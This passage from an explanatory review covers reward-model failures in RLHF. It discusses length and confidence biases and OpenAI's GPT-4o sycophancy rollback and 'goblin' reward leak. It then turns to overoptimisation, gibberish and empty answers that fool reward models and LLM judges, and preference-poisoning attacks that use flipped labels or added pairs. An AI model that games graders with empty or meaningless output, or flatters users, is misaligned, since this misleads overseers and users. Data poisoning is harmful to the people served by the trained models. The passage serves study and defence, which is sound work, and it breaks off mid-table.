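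Developers have known for years that reward models tend to prefer long answers, and some have overcorrected. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five public reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 to 180 words on average) and a padded correct answer of 477 words. The oldest model, built on a small network called DeBERTa, could not distinguish the correct answer from the incorrect one when both were short, but it usually scored the correct answer higher once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, had the opposite fault and sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a long correct one.

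On a broader mix of requests, at least one of the newer models still tends to score longer answers higher. On RewardBench 2, a standard test set for reward models that covers many kinds of request, the rank correlation between score and length was 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 for one of the newest. Some of this correlation may be justified, since a longer answer can contain more useful material. The mathematics test avoids that problem by holding correctness fixed, but it covers only one kind of task.

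Fein and colleagues also found that all five models preferred a wrong answer stated without hedging to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. Training a policy on such scores would discourage it from expressing doubt, even when doubt is warranted. Smaller features of style can also matter, such as the exclamation mark in "Sure!", which is among the features that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tries to neutralise.

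### Agreement with the user

To measure sycophancy, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a user suggestion to the prompt and recorded how often the model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | Favours a wrong suggestion | Favours a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
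| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The ideal rates are 0% and 100%. Ignorance can't explain the rates in the left-hand column, because the filtering ensured that each model ranked the right answer first before the user suggested a wrong one. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models belong to the series that supplied the gold reward in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, so even a relatively strong evaluator can reward some sycophancy as if it were quality.

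An obvious explanation is that human labellers like agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this on three datasets of human comparisons in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to rate how much each answer validated the user and to judge whether the user's claim was correct, because agreeing with a correct claim is not a fault. The model matched human judgements on about 92% of a validation set.

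| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 comparisons) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by users of a public comparison site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it occurs where agreement is appropriate. On correct factual claims, the preference for agreement was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. On mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, where an answer should disagree, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The result depends on who the labellers are, what they see and what their instructions ask for, so these figures are evidence against the simple view that people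 reward flattery in every setting.

A weak preference in the data can have a large effect after training. Among the HH-RLHF pairs in which one answer was more agreeable, people chose that answer 59% of the time. This corresponds to a score gap of 0.35, which multiplies the odds of the more agreeable answer by about 4 at β = 0.25. For Community Alignment, the multiplier is 1.5. This calculation ignores all other differences between the answers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that labellers who choose an agreeable answer because the user was right can still teach the reward model to associate agreement in general with reward.

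Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the link is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to express it in the prompt and then prefer the answer that confirms it, whereas an independent labeller may not share the mistake. If they are right, ratings from an assistant's own users are a particularly risky source of reward, because users rate answers to their own prompts.

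A language-model judge that replaces human raters can still reward sycophancy, because its instructions can favour agreement without mentioning it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, from a list of 3,602 because they seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, emphasising the values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than suppressing them. Rubrics for randomly chosen values sometimes raised agreement and sometimes lowered it. The effect is small for values selected to produce it, though the experiment covered only one small model.

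### Preferences inherited from pretraining

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so some of its preferences may come from before it was trained on preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences using exhaustive token search. They gave a reward model a prompt such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", then scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This produced a complete ranking of one-token answers that doesn't depend on what any policy writes.

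In 2025 the group had noticed that two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, gave different answers to this question. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. To see whether this was a pattern, Christian and colleagues tested ten leading public reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, on 54 versions of the prompt, half asking about the best thing and half about the worst. This time they scored only words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to measure values in text. One dictionary lists words for agency (the pursuit of individual goals, such as "success" and "skills") and communion (relationships with others, such as "friends" and "love").

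The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just how common the words are. The differences were of medium size (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, or a little under half a standard deviation). Even the Llama-based models had more communion than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words.

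#### Tracing the difference to the base models

The team next tested the language models without any reward model. Llama 3.2 3B assigned relatively high probability to agency words, and Gemma 2 2B to communion words. This pattern held in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions, so the difference exists before training uses any preference data.

A second test uses the relation between rewards and policies from the previous section. One can treat any language model as the trained version of any other and work out what reward would have turned the first into the second. For an answer y, that reward is β · log(π₂(y)/π₁(y)) plus a constant. The raw formula gives extreme values to tokens that neither model would ever write, so Christian and colleagues weighted the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

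score = ½(p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p and q are the token's probabilities under the first and second model. A token that goes from a probability of 0.1 to 0.4 scores 0.35. One that goes from a trillionth to a billionth has a much larger log-ratio but a score of almost zero.

In the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting mark. The team repeated the comparison for 21 combinations of Gemma and Llama models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every one, and the gap generally grew with model size. To check that the measure detects real changes in values, the team had also fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure identified those ten as the words that had changed most.

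#### How much preference data removes

To see whether preference data overwrites these leanings, the team trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. With a different dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. The source of the data made little difference. More data narrowed the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove it. The main reward models in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* were trained on far fewer pairs.

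That threshold does not apply to other base models. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based model, and it still differed from the Llama-based model after training on the largest dataset. Two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed clearly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text. That method may also preserve the base model's leanings, so this case doesn't show that large amounts of ordinary training would fail to remove the difference.

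These experiments measured scores for very short answers and did not train policies, so it is unclear how much the difference would affect a chat assistant's advice. The tilt formula suggests it would matter most when the policy and the reward model come from the same family, because the reference probabilities and the reward would then lean the same way and their effects would multiply. The results also make it plausible that pretraining contributed to the contrast between the Qwen and Llama reward models in the previous section, one of which encouraged invention and the other evasion.

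### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described two cases in which an unintended preference caused faults in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and the clicks probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed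 the error to too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, but a hypothetical example shows how such a change can reverse an incentive. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 lower than a plain one, and the click signal scores it 0.3 higher. With weights of 90% and 10%, the flattering answer's combined reward is 0.15 lower than the plain one's. With equal weights, it is 0.05 higher. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy divides the odds of flattery by 20 under the first weighting and multiplies them by 2.7 under the second, although the individual signals' scores are the same in both cases.

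OpenAI's tests before release missed the model's sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a candidate model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy. In A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users, people seemed to like it, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. But OpenAI had just added a reward for thumbs-up clicks to the model's training, so good thumbs-up ratings were poor evidence that the model had improved in any other way.

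The expert testers came closest to identifying the sycophancy. Some said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive quantitative results than to these impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout, OpenAI had recognised the fault. That night it changed the system prompt (the instructions that precede every conversation) to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good.

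### A reward for playfulness and the spread of goblins

The second fault was less serious, but OpenAI traced it in more detail. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), its models began to use goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI noticed the rise but did not consider the level alarming. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and a second investigation found a pattern.

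ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The system prompt's instruction to use playful language partly explained the difference, but not why the mentions became more frequent from one model to the next.

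To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward that stood out was the one intended to encourage the Nerdy personality, which scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Comparing answers to the same task is the right check under the covariance rule, but it doesn't establish that the words themselves earned the reward, because the answers containing them may also have been more playful in other ways. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the difference was positive, and it doesn't measure how large the difference was. OpenAI did not specify whether the reward came from a scalar network or from a language model with instructions.

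#### How the habit left its personality

The reward applied only to training prompts that used the Nerdy personality, yet a third of all goblin mentions came from answers without it. OpenAI tracked the words during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. This could happen because all personalities share one set of weights. If an update raises the log-odds of a rare word by the same amount under every prompt, the word's frequency grows by about the same factor under each. For example, tripling takes it from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 under one prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 under another. This explanation fits OpenAI's measurements, but OpenAI did not test it.

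The habit also spread through training data. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Training on these examples makes the words more common before reinforcement learning starts, so a reward that favours them reinforces them more often, and the next round of answers contains more of them. Fine-tuning passes the habit on even if the original reward is gone, because the model learns to imitate the examples.

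In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. The company also removed the reward that favoured these words and filtered them out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning such creatures to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent.

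### One set of scores for all users

A reward model's biases spread further than those of a labeller, who affects only the pairs he or she labels. The model scores every answer in training, and all users then receive answers from the resulting policy. OpenAI said that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in spring 2025, so a small change in scoring can alter a very large number of conversations. As with the goblins, the change can also affect answers to prompts where the reward never applied, which developers have no particular reason to check.

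Conspicuous faults were much easier to detect. A mention of a goblin in a coding session is easy to notice, and a program can count the word across millions of responses. Even so, about four months passed between the first investigation and the withdrawal of the Nerdy personality. Sycophancy is harder to count, because an evaluator has to know whether the user was right. A slight preference for one brand, political position or kind of medical advice could be harder still to detect, because each answer might look reasonable on its own.

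Neither of OpenAI's cases was an attack. The company designed both rewards for ordinary product reasons and reports no attempt by users to distort the feedback. The cases show that unintended preferences in a reward can get past a large developer's tests and reach the public, but not that an outsider could choose such a preference, plant it and keep it hidden. To do that, an outsider would need access to the data or scores and some ability to predict the effect of changing them.

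The causal evidence is also limited. OpenAI investigated its own products and did not publish the reward models, their weights, or any training runs with a single signal removed. Without such runs, the contribution of the thumbs-up reward to GPT-4o's behavior remains uncertain, because several changes were released together. The evidence for the goblin case is stronger because OpenAI compared scores directly and tracked the words through training. Both faults were discovered because people noticed them, so the two cases do not show how often less noticeable preferences reach users.

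## How text can score highly without being good

OpenAI's two faults appeared after the company changed its rewards. An unchanged reward model can also fail, because it has learned from a limited set of answers but scores any text it is given. Some text will score far higher than it should. A policy may find such text during training, or a person may search for it on purpose.

A successful search proves that a high-scoring bad answer exists, but a policy held near its reference model by a KL penalty might never write that answer.

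### The overoptimisation laws of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as optimisation continues. Human labels were too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model to provide the "gold" reward in place of human judgements. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and PPO in others.

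The gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point, two formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold reward = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are coefficients fitted to the measurements. A larger α means quality rises faster at first, and a larger β means the gains run out sooner. This β is not the KL weight from earlier sections, which was zero in all but one set of the reinforcement learning runs.

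For example, take the reinforcement learning formula with α = 1 and β = 0.4. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1 = 1.5. The gold reward therefore peaks at d = 4.5, where it is 1.79.

| KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0 |
| 225 | 15 | −1.25 |

By a KL divergence of 148, the improvement is gone, although the proxy reward would still be rising. The peak is sensitive to β, and lowering β to 0.3 moves it out to a KL divergence of 106 and raises it to 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had smaller values of β, while α under reinforcement learning hardly depended on size.

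The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000 and found that it still held. Even best-of-60,000 has a KL divergence of only about 10, and reinforcement learning reaches much higher values. Reinforcement learning also needs more divergence to achieve the same improvement, so a given KL divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under the two methods.

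#### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in the scores can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Answers that score 2 points above the mean on the proxy will then average 1 point above the mean gold score. Half the apparent gain is noise, but the average gold score still rises with the proxy score.

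Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better among the training pairs, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where extra length helps. If they are right, β measures how badly the reward model generalises, which would explain why β is smaller for larger reward models.

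The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. Adding a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without improving the gold reward at any given divergence, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but it shows the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence for a rise and fall is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

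### More preference data and repeated rounds

The 2022 experiments showed that more preference data helped, but gave no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then

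gain in gold reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The logarithm appears because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. With p = 1, 600 comparisons can support a KL divergence of about 7 and 300,000 about 13, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%.

The theoretical model assumes independent draws, so it can't learn about one answer from a similar one, which is most of what a reward model is for. The experiments are therefore more persuasive than the derivation. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. They then measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach on new prompts. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared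 with 99.0% for log M and 57% for a straight line in M. They got similar results when they reweighted sampled answers with the exponential tilt, but they did not train a policy.

Another remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the improved policy and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict that if a policy covers the same total distance d in k equal rounds, and α and β stay constant, the gold reward increases by β · d · log k. In the example above, splitting the distance to the peak into four rounds would raise the gold reward from 1.79 to 4.3.

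*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) reports less encouraging results from four rounds of training. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model supplied the gold reward. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the supervised model in each later round, gold reward stayed positive even at high divergence.

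The best results came from restarting in this way and training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Continuing from the previous round's policy worked worst. Once that policy had overoptimised, its average gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a better reward model. Wolf and colleagues link this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers, which leaves few alternatives for reinforcement learning to reinforce. The 2022 prediction assumed that a policy continues from where it stopped, but in short steps. Each of Wolf and colleagues' rounds was long enough to damage the policy, so their results don't rule out a larger benefit from shorter rounds.

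### Meaningless text that outscores good answers

A policy trained in the usual way starts from sensible answers and moves away from them. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) instead searched directly among texts that no reader would take for an answer. They tested two 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Skywork series, using only the models' scores, with no access to their weights.

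The researchers ran two versions of the search against each model and compared the resulting texts with GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts.

| Reward model | Average score, GPT-5 answers | Average score, meaningless text | Meaningless texts that beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 17.5 | 33.6 and 43.8 | 97.6% and 100% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 8.1 | 16.9 and 14.8 | 97.9% and 92.9% |

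The larger gap for the Llama model is 26 points, which on the Bradley-Terry scale means a labeller would prefer GPT-5's answer about once in 260 billion comparisons. The Llama model ranked first on RewardBench 2, whose test answers are all in ordinary language.

The reward models correctly give low scores to nearly all nonsense but badly overrate a small part of it, so strangeness alone does not explain these scores. Random sequences of tokens averaged −3.4 with the Llama model and −7.9 with the Qwen model, and at most 1% of them outscored GPT-5. In one version of the search, the score also depended on almost the whole text. Removing the last eighth lowered the average from over 30 to about 7.

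### Empty answers that pass a language-model grader

Graders that read an answer and pass or fail it have a similar weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the policy collapsed into writing only short opening phrases that announce a solution. The grader, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, kept passing these answers, even though such graders have the correct solution to compare against. The researchers then found that a single punctuation mark could sometimes pass as well.

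Other models made the same error. A survey, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), reports peak pass rates of 80% to 90% for such answers across graders that included GPT-4o, o1, Claude 4, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer graders may do better.

*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) followed a policy as it learned to exploit a grader of mathematical answers. By step 167 of one GRPO run, the policy was writing gibberish, and in one case the grader reported a final number that wasn't there. From step 169, the policy wrote nothing and received full reward. Over ten runs, the grader wrongly passed an average of 655 answers. With a version hardened against manipulation, the average fell to 42.

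Training and deliberate search found some of the same errors. The wrong answers that still passed the hardened grader were coherent mathematics, but they contained token patterns like those the paper's search had found.

### Scores that change when the meaning doesn't

Wording alone can also raise or lower an answer's score. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) took pairs of answers that a reward model had ranked correctly and tried to reverse the ranking without changing what either answer said. In one test, a language model reworded both answers, with up to 15 attempts per pair. In the other, the researchers added a stock warning to the better answer and a stock endorsement to the worse one, with up to five attempts. They used safety-related pairs from Anthropic's 2022 comparisons and pairs of true and false answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

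| Reward model | Reversed by rewording: safety | Reversed by rewording: truthfulness | Reversed by added phrases: safety | Reversed by added phrases: truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 41% | 63% | 36% | 85% |
| Skywork, Qwen 4B | 38% | 64% | 33% | 72% |
| Beaver 7B | 53% | 60% | 76% | 99% |

Beaver's developers had trained it specifically for safety, but it was the least stable of the three on the safety pairs.

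These rates come from targeted attempts to cause a reversal, so random rewording would cause far fewer reversals. The truthfulness columns also cover an unusual minority of pairs, because before any change the Skywork models agreed with only 28% of the TruthfulQA labels and Beaver with 14%, where guessing would give 50%. The added phrases are a weaker test of instability than the rewording, because a reader might reasonably trust an answer less when it ends with a warning. The rewording results are hard to dismiss, as long as the rewritten answers kept their meaning.

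An older experiment found the opposite fault, in which scores barely respond to a change in meaning. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, paired similar questions that need different answers, such as what RAM and ROM stand for. Reward models with 7 billion parameters gave the higher score to the answer that fitted the question 54% of the time. Three of the researchers, judging 100 examples, chose the fitting answer 83% of the time. The team also trained one chatbot with an ordinary reward model and another with a more consistent version, and report that the second gave more useful answers.

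### Whether a KL-penalised policy gets there

A KL penalty subtracts β · log(1/p) from the reward of a policy that switches entirely to one kind of text, where β is the KL weight and p is the probability that the reference model writes that kind of text. The penalty differs greatly between the failures described above. The probabilities in this table are invented but plausible.

| Text | Assumed probability under the reference model | log(1/p) | Penalty at β = 0.05 | Penalty at β = 0.0001 |
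|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particular meaningless text of 2,000 tokens | 1 in 20,000 for each token | 19,807 | 990 | 2.0 |
| An opening phrase and nothing else | 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.46 | 0.001 |
| A normal answer with five unusual synonyms | 1 in 10 for each synonym | 11.5 | 0.58 | 0.001 |

Zhang and colleagues' best texts gained 26 points over GPT-5's answers. At β = 0.05, this is far less than the penalty of 990. At β = 0.0001, the value that Wolf and colleagues used with their own reward models, the gain would far exceed the penalty, and the optimal policy would write gibberish. Training might still never reach that policy, because random nonsense scores worse than ordinary answers, so the first steps away from normal language would usually lower the reward. Zhang and colleagues avoided this obstacle by starting their search among meaningless texts and using no KL penalty, so they did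 not show that ordinary training would reach the errors they found.

Empty answers are much easier to reach. A phrase that the reference model writes once in 10,000 answers would turn up about 30 times in a run that scores 307,200 answers. Whether empty answers take over depends on how hard the problem is. If the grader gives 1 point to every answer it passes, the tilt multiplies correct and empty answers by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. On a problem that the reference model solves 30% of the time, correct answers remain 3,000 times as common as empty ones. But if it solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts, empty answers are ten times as common as correct ones, and at β = 0.05 they make up 91% of the optimal policy's output. Empty answers are therefore most likely to take over on hard problems, and the habit could spread from there to easier ones, as the goblins spread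 beyond the Nerdy personality.

A policy doesn't have to discover the wordings that the reward model favours, because the reference model already produces them. The KL penalty does little to discourage these wordings, because it measures how unlikely a text is under the reference model, not whether the text is good. Gao and colleagues make the related point that a small but well-aimed change can alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence. The small policies in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* are consistent with this, since they received a good deal of unmatched reward despite a KL penalty.

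## Poisoning the preference data

The scoring errors described so far arose by accident, and anyone who wants to exploit one has to find it first. Someone who can influence the preference pairs can instead teach the reward model a new preference. The attacker doesn't have to modify the reward model or the policy directly, because the developers do the training themselves on data they believe to be genuine.

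### What the attacker controls

Published attacks differ mainly in which part of the process the attacker can change.

| The attacker controls | Who might be in this position | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | A hired annotator, or someone with many accounts on a crowdsourcing site | The prompts and the answers |
| Added pairs | A contributor to a public dataset | The honest pairs already in it, and how developers use them |
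| Prompts and labels | An annotator who writes prompts as well as ranking answers | The answers, which a model writes |
| User feedback | Any user of an assistant that learns from ratings | Other users' ratings |
| The training platform | Whoever maintains the training software or runs it for others | Very little |

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways to gain control of labels. An attacker could sign up as an annotator, pay other annotators to lie, or use malware to submit false comparisons from other people's devices. Accounts and bribes cost money, so the attacker can change only a limited number of labels. But it is hard to prove that a label is false, because honest annotators often disagree and there is no right answer to check a preference against.

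Attackers also differ in how much they know. In some of the attacks below, the attacker searches the whole dataset to choose which labels to flip. An ordinary annotator could not do this, because annotators see only their own share of the data.

An attacker may not need false labels. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) simulated an attacker manipulating the comparison site LMArena by adding up to 10,000 genuine votes, about 10% of the dataset, all from the language in which a favoured model ranked highest. The study concerned model rankings, but NVIDIA has used votes from LMArena to train a reward model, so the choice of prompts could also influence training.

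### Why a small share of the data can be enough

A reward model gets direct evidence about a feature only from pairs in which the two answers differ in it. If there are few such pairs, an attacker can outweigh them by adding a small number of new ones.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, and in 50 of them exactly one answer has some rare feature, such as a recommendation of a particular brand. Honest annotators chose the answer without the feature in 45 of those pairs and the answer with it in 5. A reward model with no other information about these answers minimises its loss by giving the feature a value of log(5/45), or −2.2. An attacker then adds 100 pairs in which the answer with the feature wins, increasing the size of the dataset by only 1%. The answer with the feature now wins 105 pairs and loses 45, so the value that minimises the loss rises to log(105/45), or +0.85. At β = 0.25,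 the optimal policy divides the odds of the feature by about 6,600 before the attack and multiplies them by about 30 after it.

Developers who monitor the reward model's accuracy would hardly notice the poisoning. On 10,000 new honest pairs of the same kind, the poisoned model would get 40 more wrong than the clean one, a drop in accuracy of 0.4 percentage points. That is smaller than the sampling error of a 2,000-pair test set, which is about one point, and the developers have no clean model to compare with.

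Flipping labels takes fewer changes than adding pairs, because each flip removes a label from one side and adds one to the other. If there are 5 favourable labels and 45 unfavourable ones, flipping 30 of the unfavourable labels leaves 35 to 15. Reaching the same ratio by adding pairs would take 100 new favourable ones, for a total of 105 to 45. The 30 flips change 0.3% of the data, but the attacker needs access to those particular labels.

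Common features are much harder to shift. If 5,000 of the 10,000 pairs concerned the feature and honest labels went 4,500 to 500 against it, the attacker would have to add 10,000 pairs to reach the same value. For a given mix of pairs, the number the attacker needs grows in proportion to the dataset, so with ten times as much data, reversing the preference for the rare feature would take 1,000 added pairs, still 1%.

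These counts only illustrate the mechanism, since a real reward model also generalises from similar answers.

### Attacks that affect every prompt

#### Longer answers through flipped labels

*RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced RankPoison, an attack that makes a model write longer answers. Companies often charge by the token, so longer answers can cost users or providers more. In a public dataset of about 330,000 pairs, the team flipped 5% of the labels marking which answer was less harmful. They chose pairs in which the answer labeled less harmful was much shorter but a clean reward model gave both answers similar scores. Flipping these labels teaches the reward model to favor length while doing little damage to what it learns about safety. The team then used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model against the poisoned reward model.

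For comparison, they also flipped the same number of labels at random among the pairs in which the shorter answer had won.

| Training labels | Average answer length in tokens | Answers longer than the clean model's | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 63 | – | 7.4% |
| 5% flipped at random | 74 | 57.1% | 13.7% |
| 5% flipped by RankPoison | 86 | 73.1% | 9.9% |

The poisoned reward model scored the longer answer higher in only 50% of test pairs, compared with 42% for the clean model, and its accuracy at identifying the safer answer fell by just one point. Removing a mild preference for short answers was apparently enough to make the policy's answers 36% longer on average. The method had a much larger effect on punctuation. Flipping 5% of the labels to favour exclamation marks raised their frequency in the policy's answers from 1.7% to 76.3%.

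RankPoison requires access to the entire dataset, which the team describes as a worst case. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters.

#### Promoting or demoting a particular answer

Wu and colleagues, who include several members of the RankPoison team, tried to raise or lower the rank of one target answer. They took 30,000 pairs labelled for harmlessness and flipped the labels of pairs containing answers similar to the target. To make the reward model tests difficult, they tried to promote the answer that a clean reward model scored lowest and demote the one it scored highest. Flipping 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, succeeded every time for both promotion and demotion.

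The effect largely persisted through reinforcement learning. A clean policy selected a randomly chosen target less than 1% of the time, but the poisoned policy selected it 93% of the time with 1% of labels flipped and 99% of the time with 5% flipped.

These figures probably overstate the risk to other datasets. Wu and colleagues explain that this dataset contains many identical answers, so an attacker can flip the labels on many copies of the target. They also ran the language-model experiment only once. Their attacks on reward models for three simulated robots varied widely in success, and for two of the robots the success rate was only just over 50% even with 10% of labels flipped.

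#### Praise and criticism through added pairs

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-Venom*, added new preference pairs and left the existing labels unchanged. Their attacker wants a model to mention a company or group in a positive or negative way. The six targets included Coca Cola, Pfizer and refugees. Google's PaLM 2 wrote the poisoned answers by imitating answers that people had preferred and adding the mention. The team added 3,500 pairs (1% of the original data) to Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), whose labels come from Reddit votes, and 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF.

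They then tested how often a reward model scored a poisoned answer above the answer that people had originally preferred.

| Dataset | Tone of the mention | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Positive | 30.5% | 95.2% |
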